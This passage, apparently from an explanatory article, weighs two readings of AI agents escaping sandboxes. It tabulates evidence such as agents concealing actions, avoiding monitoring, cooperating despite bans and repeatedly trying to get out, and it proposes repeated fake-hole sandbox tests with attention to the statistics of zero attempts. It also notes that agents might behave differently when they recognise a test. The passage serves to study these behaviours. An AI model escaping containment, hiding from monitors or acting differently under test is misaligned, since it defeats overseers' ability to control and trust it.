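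| Records of what they did | They treated outside systems as part of the task and hid nothing | They concealed their actions or avoided monitoring |
| How several agents came to cooperate | Developers had set them up to share a task | They began cooperating on their own, or despite a ban |
| The same task, repeated with a clear ban | They stop trying to get out | They keep trying |
| Better sandboxes, tested with more capable models | Escapes become rarer | Models keep finding new ways out |

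Repeating the task would be especially useful. Researchers could put an agent in a well-built sandbox with a fake hole, tell it not to leave, and count how often it tries. Counting attempts matters more than counting escapes, because a perfect sandbox would prevent every escape whichever reading is right.

Finding no attempts would mean little without many repetitions. If an agent makes no attempt in *n* independent runs, researchers can be about 95% confident only that the true rate is below 3 ÷ *n*. After 300 such runs the rate could still be about 1%, and a company that ran the agent 10,000 times a day could expect up to 100 attempts daily. The agents might also behave differently because they recognise the test, as Bengio warned in Delhi. Attempts that continued despite a ban would therefore be good evidence for Bengio's reading, but an absence of attempts would be weaker evidence for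 LeCun's unless the agents also made none in ordinary use.
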